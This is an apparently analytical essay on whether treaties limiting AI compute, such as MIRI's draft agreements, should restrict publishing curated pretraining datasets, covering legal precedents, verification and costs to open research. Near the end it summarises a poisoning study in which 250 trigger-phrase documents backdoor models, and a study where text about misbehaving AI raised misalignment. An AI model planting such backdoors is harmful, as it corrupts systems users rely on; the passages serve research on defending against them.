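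This estimate is generous because it treats all progress on data as dependent on publication, when a company could keep improving its own text and use it in permitted runs. The people most affected would be those without their own curators, probably including most people who could hide only 16 chips.

### Whether curators can keep improving the text

Curators may not have another 100-fold gain to find, since most public datasets already select from the same archive, Common Crawl. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) makes the related argument that filtering can't raise a dataset's quality above that of the best text people have written. To go further, a model has to construct better examples itself, perhaps by spending a long time on each problem, which takes more work and computing. If filtering had only a threefold gain left, for example, a 10²²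 run would eventually match a 3 × 10²² run of today, still well short of 10²⁴.

Automation could have the opposite effect. Patel and Han credit Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, with observing that much past progress on data came from trial and error that automated researchers could do. The automated researchers would build a dataset, train a model on it and check whether the score improved. Forethought adds that experiments can reuse the same text, so running more of them doesn't require more data.

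*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) argues that a limit on computing may also slow the search for efficient methods, because researchers need computing to test their ideas. The MIRI limits look too loose to slow data curation much. Each model in the main FineWeb-Edu comparison took about 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below the level that needs approval. The team's 80,000 H100-hours of ablations would take 16 H100s about seven months. The million hours behind DCLM would take the same chips seven years, so the limits would slow a project of that size.

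The draft might still cover some of this work. It counts a large search over training settings as a single training run, and an inspector could argue that a long series of dataset comparisons should be counted the same way. It also restricts some AI research directly, whatever the size of the experiment.

### Lowering the limits in response

Scher and colleagues expected some progress to continue, so they made the limits in their draft adjustable. A technical body would test models from monitored runs to see what a given amount of computing could now achieve. Its director could lower a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. The maximum size of an unmonitored cluster could also be lowered, with 8 H100s mentioned as a possible next step.

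A lower limit would be harder to enforce, because smaller clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think that inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult. They already call the limit of 16 chips challenging. To cancel out a data gain of 1.51 times a year, governments would have to cut that limit to 8 chips after about 20 months and to a single chip after less than seven years. If the gain were threefold a year, they would reach a single chip in two and a half years. A limit that low would cover many people who own one powerful machine for ordinary reasons.

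Publication does help the technical body judge when to lower the limit. When someone releases a better dataset, the body can download it, train a few small models and estimate how much compute it saves. If curators kept the dataset private and used it only in runs below 10²² FLOP, inspectors would see neither the text nor the models and might not learn that the limit needed lowering.

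## How draft agreements and existing law would treat a published dataset

MIRI's draft agreement would require governments to prevent the publication of some AI research, but it has no rule for datasets, and its wording leaves unclear whether they are covered. Existing law mostly favours publication. US export rules exempt published information, American courts protect much technical writing as speech, and the EU and California make developers disclose more about their training data.

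### What the MIRI draft covers

Article VIII of the draft by Scher and colleagues would restrict research that moves AI materially closer to superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. This includes improvements to methods for training general-purpose AI that would significantly raise capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce the computational resources required to develop such systems". The article would not restrict research for a particular application, such as drug discovery, as long as it doesn't advance general abilities. MIRI kept this wording in its May 2026 summary.

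A division of the agreement's technical body would sort restricted research into two classes. Member states would have to monitor Controlled Research and let the division review it. They would have to prevent Banned Research and could not assist it by funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it. The publishing ban covers only Banned Research, and the draft doesn't settle whether a team may publish Controlled Research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that high-risk organisations should submit such work to inspectors before publishing it.

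It isn't clear that curating a dataset is a "method for training". Article II of the draft defines a different phrase, "methods used to create frontier models", which explicitly includes data curation and data generation, but Article VIII doesn't use that phrase. An official who wanted to restrict FineWeb could cite the definition as evidence that the drafters meant to cover curation. Hugging Face could answer that the drafters had a phrase covering curation and chose a different one.

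Even if curation is a method, a dataset is its product. Hugging Face's filtering experiments are research in the ordinary sense, while the 15 trillion tokens are web pages that the filters kept. Someone could argue that posting the pages shares the research, since a recipient can learn a good deal about a filter from what it kept. Scher, the first-named author of the draft agreement, writes that an agreement "might" restrict improvements to training data and that negotiators may find such improvements hard to define. His uncertainty is fairly good evidence that the drafters hadn't settled the matter.

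A case could depend on the meaning of two other expressions in Article VIII. The first, "such systems", could mean any general-purpose AI or only AI that approaches superintelligence. On the narrower reading, a publisher could argue that a saving measured on a 1.7-billion-parameter model is not evidence about the systems the article covers. The second, "dramatically", has no numerical threshold.

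#### The whitelist and the training data

For training runs that need approval, Article IV lets inspectors read the training data under supervision but not take copies away. Inspectors must also check that the training code uses only techniques on an approved whitelist.

There is no corresponding list of approved data. If a developer trained an ordinary transformer on DCLM-Baseline, the training code would pass the whitelist check no matter how much computing the data selection had saved, because the classifier that selected the pages ran long before training began.

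The inspectors could still refuse a training run because of its data, since the draft doesn't limit their reasons for refusal. In their notes on a later article, Scher and colleagues also suggest checking training data for signs that a developer is preparing a model for dangerous tasks, such as automating AI research. But developers would have no list of prohibited data to consult beforehand.

### The earlier draft and an older treaty

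The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has an earlier version of the same agreement. Its *Article VIII* restricts improvements in "the methods used to create frontier models, as defined in Article II". The definition in *Article II* names data curation and data generation, so the restriction clearly covers curation.

The earlier version also sets a much lower threshold, restricting any improvement to these methods that would "improve model capabilities or the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use". A filter that saved 5% of the computing would meet that threshold, though it would hardly be "dramatic" under the later wording. The earlier article also does not explicitly permit application-specific research, as the later one does, so a better collection of medical text might need a ruling too.

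The earlier version is more lenient on training runs. *Article IV* on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies site gives inspectors supervised access to the data but has no whitelist. The developer may go ahead if the international agency doesn't respond within 30 days or extend its deadline. The later version narrows the restriction on research and tightens control over the training runs that would use that research. For datasets, this moves part of the decision from when they are published to when someone trains on them.

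An older draft treaty is built around a global compute cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. It defines "algorithmic improvement" as an advance in algorithms, methodologies, architectures or techniques that either improves AI capabilities or reduces the computing, data, time or cost of developing advanced systems. A better curation technique could easily meet that definition. But the definition mentions data only as something a developer might need less of, so it is again unclear whether the dataset itself would be covered.

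The doubt makes no practical difference, because no article of that treaty restricts algorithmic improvement. Its drafters accepted that AI development would need less computing over time, so they had governments review the cap at least once a year. Anyone could publish FineWeb-Edu, and governments would respond, if at all, by lowering the cap. This protects researchers from censorship, but governments would have to keep lowering the cap to keep up with progress, and lower caps are harder to enforce.

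### Four datasets under the two MIRI drafts

To see how much the wording matters, we can imagine that the agreement was already in force when each of four datasets was released, with the public alternatives that existed at the time.

| Dataset | Earlier wording | November 2025 wording | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A raw Common Crawl snapshot | not restricted | not restricted | it improves no method |
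| The Pile | probably restricted | probably not restricted | any improvement counts under the earlier wording |
| FineWeb-Edu | restricted | undecided | whether a large gain on exam questions is "dramatic" |
| DCLM-Baseline with its classifier | restricted | undecided, but the likeliest of the four to be restricted | whether curation is a training method |

"Restricted" here means only that the technical body would have to classify the work. The body could still classify it as Controlled and let the publisher go ahead.

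A new Common Crawl snapshot would clearly fall outside both drafts, which restrict better methods but not the supply of material. The organisation runs much the same software over a newer web, so it supplies fresh material without improving any method. This outcome is a little odd, since the other three datasets depend heavily on Common Crawl's archive, and pipelines that rewrite poor pages have made raw text more useful.

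Under the earlier wording, which covers even small improvements, a ruling on the Pile would depend on the evidence available at the time. EleutherAI's own tests showed a clear gain on biomedical papers, which would probably be enough for the Pile to be covered. Patel and Han's later comparison, in which the Pile did worse than OpenWebText, might have led the same reviewers to decide that it was not covered. Neither set of results shows the kind of saving that the November wording requires.

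FineWeb-Edu falls under the earlier wording because it clearly makes training more efficient for some purposes. Under the later wording, a reviewer would have to decide whether to judge it by its ninefold saving on MMLU or by its average gain of about 2% across all the tests its makers used. The baseline also matters, because Hugging Face released FineWeb-Edu within weeks of DCLM-Baseline, which did better in the DataComp-LM team's comparison. A ruling could therefore have depended on which team published first.

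DCLM-Baseline comes closest to the November wording. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on it roughly matched Llama 2 on the core tasks after training on a seventh as many tokens, and the classifier lets others select more text of the same kind. If the technical body banned the work, it would have to decide separately about the selected text, the classifier file, the paper, and the sentence that names the two collections the classifier learned to imitate. That sentence is the easiest to pass on and arguably the closest to a "method". The selected text explains the least but saves a recipient the most work.

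#### Datasets that already exist

In reality all four are already public, and neither draft has a rule for old datasets. The November draft has a rule for old models. It limits their further training but not the use of released weights, which nobody could prevent.

The same reasoning would exempt existing datasets, but the draft doesn't apply it to them. The draft lists hosting as a forbidden way to assist Banned Research, and a website that keeps a dataset online is still hosting it after the agreement takes effect. Hugging Face would need a ruling on whether it could keep FineWeb-Edu online. The technical body's director could also use the thirty-day emergency power to change which research is restricted, so a site might have to remove a dataset overnight.

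### Possible rules for datasets

Negotiators could resolve most of this with a clause specifically about datasets. None of the MIRI texts contains one, so the rules compared here are hypothetical except where a named source proposes them.

#### Exempting all datasets

The simplest clause would exempt datasets and rely on limits on computing. Its main advantage is that governments could comply with it. They can't recall text that is already public, and there is enough of it to supply the training runs that the MIRI limits allow. Inspectors could concentrate on chips, and researchers would know that the agreement allowed them to publish datasets.

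The main problem with a full exemption is that a laboratory can put the results of restricted work into text. It could have a very capable model write a trillion tokens of worked solutions and publish them as a dataset. Other developers could train on the solutions and acquire some of that model's ability, even if nobody had released its weights or explained a method. The exemption would cover this dataset just as it would cover a collection of old newspapers.

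#### A limit on the compute multiplier

A clause could instead restrict any dataset that cuts the computing needed for training by more than a stated factor, such as 2. This would target the savings that could undermine a compute cap. It would also replace "dramatically" with a number, and Scher and colleagues favour numerical limits on training because such limits prevent disputes over interpretation. Measuring the savings would take relatively little computing, since two runs the size of those in the FineWeb-Edu comparison would take 16 H100s between five and twelve days at the speeds used earlier for the MIRI limits.

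But a publisher could split an improvement across several releases. Three releases that each saved a factor of 1.9 over the previous one would all pass, and together they would save a factor of 6.9. Reviewers could prevent this by comparing every release with a fixed set of 2025 datasets. But if data kept improving by 1.51 times a year, ordinary progress would reach the factor-of-2 limit in about 20 months, and every better dataset after that would break the rule.

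The choice of test would cause even more trouble, because a team could design a dataset to do badly on the official test and well elsewhere. Reviewers would still have to use judgement in choosing how to measure the number, even though it would look precise.

#### Restricting hazardous content

*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) argues that policies based on model size rest on the outdated assumption that the largest models create most of the risk. It proposes paying more attention to the combination of data and models, partly because regulators could then use existing rules for sensitive data. The Biosecurity Data Levels for pathogen data follow a similar principle. Such rules affect relatively few people, and the reason for them is easy to explain.

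Scher proposes a related rule to prevent models that could automate the work of improving AI. An agreement might require that code make up no more than 5% of a model's training tokens, and that the finished model score below some level on tests of AI research. A run at 10²⁴ FLOP with 20 tokens per parameter would use 1.8 trillion tokens, so 90 billion of them could be code. The rule would limit what developers train on, but anyone could still publish code datasets.

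Content rules would do little to limit general capability, since a dataset like FineWeb-Edu would save nearly as much computing without its hazardous pages or its code. Officials would also have to classify programming tutorials, mathematical proofs and web pages with a few lines of code, and a developer near the 5% limit would have a strong interest in those decisions.

#### Allowing old datasets and reviewing new ones

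A clause could make everything published before a certain date free to use and require review of anything later. This would avoid attempting a recall and match how the November draft treats released weights. It would also fit one of Scher's proposals for training runs, under which reviewers would accept known algorithms and examine new ones that could matter to frontier AI.

It is hard to define what counts as a new dataset. Hugging Face could run its old filters over next month's crawl, producing new text with no new method. Someone could also publish a list of the best pages in FineWeb, which would contain no new text but could work like a new dataset for anyone who had FineWeb. A review that covered only large files would miss the list, while one that covered lists, classifiers and prompts would include a great deal of ordinary research.

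Even so, this is the most workable of the four designs for an agreement like MIRI's, because it restricts only the part of the supply that governments can still influence. A sensible version would let publishers update old datasets with the same filters and would concentrate on two kinds of release: new selection methods and text written by models stronger than the public ones. It would still need a way to measure improvement in hard cases, so it would have the same problems with multipliers on a smaller scale.

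### Checking whether people comply

A public dataset is easy to find because its publisher wants people to use it. Scher points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency already collects open scientific literature as part of its inspections, and thinks governments could monitor published AI research in the same way. They might miss files that circulate privately, but they would be very unlikely to miss a public dataset like FineWeb.

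Private curation is much harder to detect. To enforce the research restrictions, Scher and colleagues propose in Article IX that the United States and China interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. The earlier version, *Article IX* on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies site, also called for monitoring researchers' whereabouts. Each country would need its own agency to explain the rules and penalise violations.

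These methods depend on having few people to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers and that the top conferences attract about 70,000 people. More people can probably improve a dataset than design a frontier model. Two master's students built OpenWebText, and a small team generated billions of tokens of Portuguese text on 16 old chips. Hugging Face had about 8 million users in April 2025. Few of them could match its FineWeb team, but a list of staff at the top companies would leave out many people who could do useful work.

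Chip monitoring would catch only some of this work. Scher cites an earlier finding that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s to develop. Curation can also require little compute. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, could run the FineWeb-Edu classifier over all of FineWeb in about 16 days, or generate FinePhrase in about 38 days. The agreement would allow text generation even in monitored facilities, because it is inference, the ordinary use of a finished model.

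Barnett expects that states unwilling to let inspectors into military data centres may also refuse access to classified AI research in government laboratories. An agreement could then stop a university from publishing a corpus while a defence ministry secretly improved its own. Interviews with human researchers would be even less useful if AI systems came to do most of the research.

#### Inspecting data at the point of training

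Inspectors would have a better chance of detecting a privately made dataset when someone took it to a monitored facility for a large training run. Scher catalogues 28 verification methods, including a review of training data for forbidden improvements. He suggests an agreement might limit the share of AI-generated text, the models developers may use to generate it or the subjects it covers. Inspectors could run programs that detect AI-written text, but they would also need proof that the developer trained on the files it showed them. Researchers have proposed ways to prove this, but Scher says these methods aren't ready for use.

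Public datasets could make inspection easier. The technical body could keep a digital fingerprint of every document in the approved public collections and check a developer's files against those fingerprints. About 99% of the mixture for Germany's Soofi S came from published sources, so inspectors of a similar run might need to read only the remaining 1% closely. The comparison wouldn't identify a clever new selection from approved documents, because every document in it would match. To detect one, inspectors would have to look at which documents were missing and how often the others were repeated.

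The technical body could also test the finished model. If it scored much better than other models trained with the same amount of computing, better data would be one possible explanation. Scher treats such a result as grounds for further investigation rather than proof, partly because nobody can predict very well what a training run will produce.

Legal penalties might achieve more than any of this. Scher guesses that work on frontier AI would fall to between 1% and 10% of its former level if it became a crime, but calls the figure speculative. For datasets, the reduction would probably be greatest among people who publish under their own names and have employers, who are also the easiest to observe. An agreement could therefore greatly reduce open curation but have much less effect on secret curation.

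### What US law allows a government to stop

#### Export controls

The US Commerce Department requires licences for sending certain technology and software abroad. Under its "deemed export" rule, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export. But the regulations exclude most unclassified technology and software that someone has published, for example by posting it on a public website without restricting further distribution. The exceptions include some encryption software.

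A company might therefore need a licence to send a controlled file to one laboratory abroad, but not to post the same file for everyone. This gives publishers a reason to avoid controlled access, because a dataset released only to approved users would lose the exemption for published information. The loss would matter only if the control list covered the dataset's contents, and it is unlikely to cover ordinary web text.

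The US Commerce Department came closest to regulating pretraining datasets in January 2025, when it issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule exempted open weights and did not add pretraining text to the control list. In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

Another US regulation does control datasets directly. Since April 2025 the Justice Department has restricted transfers of large collections of Americans' sensitive personal data, such as genomes and health records, to China and several other countries. The rule excludes information already lawfully available in widely distributed media, so it mainly protects data that isn't public.

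#### Secrecy laws

Scher and colleagues cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent for restricting research. Under the Act, information about making nuclear weapons is restricted from the moment someone thinks of it, even a private citizen working without government documents, until officials decide to release it. This "born secret" rule shows that Congress can regulate a whole subject in advance, though nuclear weapon design is a far narrower subject than text that helps a model learn.

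Scher and colleagues also cite the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government order an inventor not to publish a patent application. The government has imposed hundreds of these orders on cryptography. The Act doesn't affect dataset publishers who don't apply for a patent, and most don't. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that both laws show such measures are feasible but don't show that they would work for AI.

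#### Free speech

In 1979 the US government used the Atomic Energy Act to get a temporary order from a federal judge stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Before an appeals court could decide whether the order was constitutional, a newspaper printed similar information, and the government dropped the case. The courts therefore never settled whether the First Amendment, which protects free speech, allows the "born secret" rule, under which information about nuclear weapons is classified as soon as it exists. The case also shows that an order against one publisher can become useless once another publishes similar information.

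A later dispute concerned encryption software, which the government regulated as a weapon under its arms export rules until 1996. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program and sued over the licence he needed. In 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed that his source code was speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on it. The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so *Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than people often assume. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

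A court might treat a dataset as speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law restricting the sale of records about doctors' prescriptions, and wrote that creating and sharing information is speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it said that selecting and arranging other people's speech can be expressive. FineWeb is arguably both information and a selection of other people's speech. But its makers used a program to choose the pages, and in *Moody* Justice Barrett questioned whether choices made by an AI system express a human opinion.

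The government's best argument would be that a pretraining dataset is a component for building a machine, and that hardly anyone reads it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did. A court could reason similarly about text used mainly to train models. It would still have to consider that the pages in FineWeb are, or were, freely available on the web, and that few of them are dangerous to read.

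An international agreement would not remove this obstacle. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court rejected the idea that a treaty can give the government powers that the Constitution denies it. Congress would have to pass a law to carry out Article VIII, and publishers could challenge that law. A narrow ban on publishing text written by a restricted model would have a reasonable chance of surviving, but a general ban on publishing better selections of public web pages would be much more likely to be struck down.

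### Laws that require disclosure

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of the content they trained on. In the European Commission's template, they name the large public datasets they used and list the websites they scraped most. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for older ones. The Act lets the Commission fine violators from August 2026. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some paperwork but must still publish the summary.

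California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post information about their training data, including where it came from, whether it contains copyrighted, personal or synthetic material, and whether and why they cleaned or modified it. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing among other things that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment and takes its trade secrets. A dataset publisher could also invoke the First Amendment to challenge a ban on publication.

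Neither law makes a company release its training text, so both are compatible with a restriction on datasets. A government could forbid Hugging Face to host a new dataset and still require a company that had trained on it to name the dataset. The laws would also help inspectors, who could start from the published summaries.

A restriction on publishing methods would conflict with disclosure laws more than a restriction on publishing datasets would. AB 2013 requires developers to explain the purpose of their data cleaning, and a short explanation can be enough for a competitor, as Microsoft's remark about "educational level" was for Hugging Face. Regulators would need to decide how much detail about its pipeline a company could include in a required disclosure without breaking the restriction.

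### Governments that pay for open data

Several governments also fund the work that an agreement might restrict. The European Union contributes about €20 million to OpenEuroLLM, which is publishing its training data, and has funded HPLT, the web collection that supplied much of Soofi S's German text. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation committed $75 million to an Allen Institute for AI project to build fully open models for science. The institute publishes the Dolma datasets. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which has Chinese government support, has released large collections of Chinese web text.

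Article VIII forbids assisting Banned Research, including by funding it. Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments could start restricting domestic research by focusing on publication and funding. Cutting grants would probably be the quickest way for the United States to influence open datasets, because the government would not need to win a free-speech case first. It would have little effect on publishers such as NVIDIA and Hugging Face, which can pay for their own work.

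The technical body would have to decide whether these programmes improve general training methods or only extend existing ones to more material. Either MIRI draft would probably target a grant for a classifier that made every model cheaper to train. A grant to digitise German newspapers and run them through an existing filter would be easier to defend, because it would add German text, which is scarce, without changing the method.

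## What restricting publication would cost open science

Restricting new datasets would affect people who study language models as well as people who build them. Researchers can answer some questions with a model's weights alone, but to answer others they have to search the model's training data or train new models on text whose contents they know.

### Memorisation, and why weights aren't enough

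If a novelist suspects that a developer trained an open-weight model on her book, she can download the model and measure how well it predicts a passage. If it does unusually well, it may have memorised the passage, or the passage may be full of stock phrases that any model would predict, and she can't tell which from the weights.

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that separates the two explanations. The researchers removed 7,540 documents that matched their test material from DCLM-Baseline, then inserted book passages, biographies, exam questions and other texts between the remaining documents. They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They then trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens, and trained otherwise identical models without the inserted texts for comparison.

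Because the assignment was random, the texts with zero copies are a fair comparison group, so the team could test how well standard methods tell, using only a model's predictions, whether a text was in its training data. The table gives the best method's score for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Copies in training | Book passages | Biographies | Exam questions |
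|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

So these methods could give the novelist a reliable answer if her passage appeared dozens of times in the training text, but they would hardly help her if it appeared only once.

Researchers also need known training text to test whether such methods work. An earlier test set labelled Wikipedia articles from before a model's cutoff date as seen and later ones as unseen, but other researchers showed that a method could do well on it just by telling old articles from new ones. Teams that start from somebody else's weights have a similar problem. *Memory Dial* (2026), another memorisation study, acknowledges that its ready-made models may already have been trained on the benchmark questions.

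Wei and colleagues also found ways to reduce memorisation. Inserted texts were memorised less when the same number of copies appeared in 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, and when they appeared only in the first quarter of training, the model had forgotten them by the end. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) argues that people overrate word-for-word memorisation as a privacy threat, especially for text that appeared fewer than four times. Wei and colleagues' results for single copies fit that view, but with 16 copies in the smaller corpus, an attacker who already knew most of a person's biography could infer the missing details almost every time.

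### Searching the training text

Test contamination is easier to study when the training text is public. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for reworded benchmark questions in Olmo 3's training data. They searched a 1% sample of its pretraining text and all of its later training data, about 260 GB in total. For each question, a program found the passages closest in meaning, and a language model then judged whether solving the task in a passage would be enough to solve the question.

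They found at least one such duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems they checked from CodeForces, a programming contest site. No standard cleaning method removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. The MBPP result is less surprising than it sounds, because any large collection of code will contain exercises like flattening a nested list. A more embarrassing finding was that one of Olmo's later training sets contained about half of a logic-puzzle benchmark word for word, an error the Olmo team has since fixed.

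To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on reworded questions from half of a reasoning benchmark, at about the rate they had found in Olmo's data (4 items in 10,000). Scores on the other half rose by 10 to 11 points. But in Wei and colleagues' experiment, copies of exam questions in the pretraining text mostly didn't help with other questions from the same exam, so the effect probably depends on when and how a model is trained on the material. Someone with only the weights would have trouble detecting any of this, since the usual memorisation tests rely on matching strings, which reworded questions don't produce.

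Tracing a particular answer to its sources requires the whole corpus. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a public tool that compares an answer from an OLMo model with all 4.6 trillion tokens of its training data. The team sorted every position in that text alphabetically by the words that follow it. To find the longest match for a phrase, the program looks up where the phrase would fall in the sorted list and compares it with the entries on either side. Tracing an average answer takes about 4.5 seconds. In one example, OLMo solved a competition problem, and the tool found a line of its calculation verbatim in the training data.

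Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that a document caused the answer. The tool also misses disguised copying. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in a long piece of code breaks it into short matches that many documents share. Still, other researchers have found uses for the tool. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied it to an OLMo model's moral judgements and found that 86% of the matching text was in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1% in its decisions.

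Copyright and consent audits also start from the text. Proof News could report that the Pile contained YouTube subtitles because anyone could inspect the dataset. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) describes an earlier audit of C4, Dolma and RefinedWeb that tracked the source websites' crawling rules and terms of service over time and found growing restrictions on AI training. The Swiss team behind Apertus decided whose opt-outs to check by ranking web domains according to how much text each contributed to two public corpora, FineWeb and FineWeb-2 (*Apertus*, 2025).

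How much of a work a model retains also matters for copyright, and estimates of this depend on the measure used. In one comparison by Wei and colleagues, four copies in the training data were enough to make a model significantly better at predicting a Wikipedia passage, but a test of whether it could continue the passage word for word showed no difference until there were 16 copies.

### Where a model's behaviour comes from

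In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues sampled up to 500,000 documents from each dataset behind three open model families and used language models to classify them by political leaning. Most documents in the pretraining sets were neutral, but there were 1.7 to 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. Across eight policy issues, the positions in the text correlated at 0.88 with the models' positions. The correlation is strong but based on few issues, and the team didn't retrain a model on different text to see whether its positions changed.

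Researchers can answer some questions about bias using only a model's weights, without its training text. For example, *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compares seven open-weight base models with their chat versions and concludes that geopolitical bias enters during post-training, the stages after pretraining. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2026) examines another kind of bias by asking Olmo 3 to make 4,442 arbitrary choices, such as naming a random butterfly (it always chose the monarch). It found that the preferences that survived a change of wording mostly dated from pretraining instead.

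Vo and colleagues could establish the stage at which the biases arose by comparing published checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. They needed the public training data to investigate which text was responsible, and even then they could trace only a small fraction of the biases to a particular training example.

An experimenter can get a firmer answer by changing the text and training again. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added documents that began with ordinary text from the Pile, followed by a trigger phrase and gibberish. The attack failed with 100 of these documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest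 models' training tokens.

Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute took part in that work, and Anthropic could presumably have used its own text. A second experiment depended more on open science. The team took a Pythia model, which EleutherAI had trained on the Pile, from halfway through its training and continued training it with poisoned text. EleutherAI had published the code, the intermediate checkpoints and the training program's internal state, so the team could test another attack without paying for full training runs.

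Researchers have used the same approach to study the origins of misaligned behaviour. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI systems. Adding synthetic documents about badly behaved AI made the models behave worse, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects but didn't remove them. Nobody could run this experiment on a finished model's weights, because it tests how different pretraining data would have changed the model.

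### Experiments on pretraining itself

Public corpora also give researchers a common starting point. For example, *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) trained three model designs on each of three datasets to study whether models over-prescribe opioids to some kinds of patients. Two of the datasets were FineWeb and SlimPajama, cut to 89 billion tokens to match the paper's own dataset. Other researchers can download both and check the comparison.

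The daVinci-LLM project has published more details of its work than most projects. Besides the weights, Qin and colleagues released a checkpoint for every 5,000 training steps, the training logs, and the results of their ablations, including failed ones. They also rated each data source from 0 to 9 by how heavily it had been processed. At level 3, for example, a small classifier has selected the pages. At level 4 a model has cleaned up the wording, and at level 5 it has added reasoning that the original left out.

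Qin and colleagues' ablations suggest that heavier processing generally helps, and that a model stops benefiting from some subjects sooner than others. They adjusted the mixture accordingly, and questions with answers made up 70% of the last trillion tokens. They point out that the developers of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 published no such ablations. Without them, a university team could spend months on an idea that those companies had already found not to work.

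Even the case for restriction depends on this openness. Patel and Han could measure a 12-fold gain from better data only because seven years of datasets were available to download. If publication stopped, outsiders would find it much harder to measure how fast data was improving, and therefore to judge whether a restriction was still needed.

### Who would lose most

Companies with their own curators would lose the least. University groups can sometimes borrow chips, but they have much more trouble replacing a good corpus. For their memorisation study, Wei and colleagues used about 200,000 hours on A100s, an older chip than the H100, through a US government programme and NVIDIA. They trained on text from the much larger DataComp-LM project. Without that text, they would have needed a far larger budget or had to use worse data.

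*Systematic Explorations for Data-Efficient LLM Training* (2026), a University of Washington doctoral thesis, points out that the cost of pretraining already limits how much of it scientists can study. Under a restriction, anyone who needed newer text would also have to pay to curate it.

The best evidence on smaller countries and languages comes from Linåker and colleagues, who interviewed 17 developers from 14 open-model projects in North America, Europe, Africa and Asia. The developers' reasons included open science, wider access to AI, building up a regional industry, and getting their languages represented. They were already committed to open projects, so the interviews show what they hope to achieve but don't measure what they would lose under a restriction. Still, some of those goals are hard to pursue without shared files. BigScience, for example, built the multilingual BLOOM model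 with over 1,000 contributors from 66 countries and a French public supercomputer.

Research on these languages often depends on data that others have already collected. *IndoBias* (2026) studied how bias develops in Indonesian models by training one from scratch on three existing collections, which were Wikipedia, a set of news articles, and CC-100, a corpus covering more than 100 languages. A rule that let people apply existing filters to new languages would spare much of this work, but one that restricted every new corpus would seriously hinder it. The broader rule would also prevent very little, since a modest Indonesian corpus would barely improve a frontier English model.

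### Substitutes for open release

Researchers could continue some of this work without new public datasets. The table shows how seven kinds of study would fare if they had to rely on one substitute.

| Study | Older corpora only | Small samples only | Downloads for approved users | Secure enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation, Wei and colleagues | survives | badly weakened | survives | only with large-scale training inside |
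| Test contamination, Spiesberger and colleagues | older models only | partly survives | survives | survives |
| Tracing answers, Liu and colleagues | older models only | lost | no longer open to the public | counts of matches, but not the documents |
| Poisoning, Souly and colleagues | survives | small models only | survives | only with large-scale training inside |
| Political content, Ceron and colleagues | older datasets only | survives | survives | survives |
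| Text about AI, Tice and colleagues | misses recent discussion | small models only | survives | only with large-scale training inside |
| Consent audits | older crawls only | rough estimates | survives | survives |

#### Older corpora

The datasets that are already public would remain available, so researchers could use them instead for free. They suit questions about how models learn in general. An old cutoff date can even be useful. Wei and colleagues took some of their insertions from Wikipedia articles about events after DCLM-Baseline ends, so they could be fairly confident that the text didn't appear elsewhere in the model's training data.

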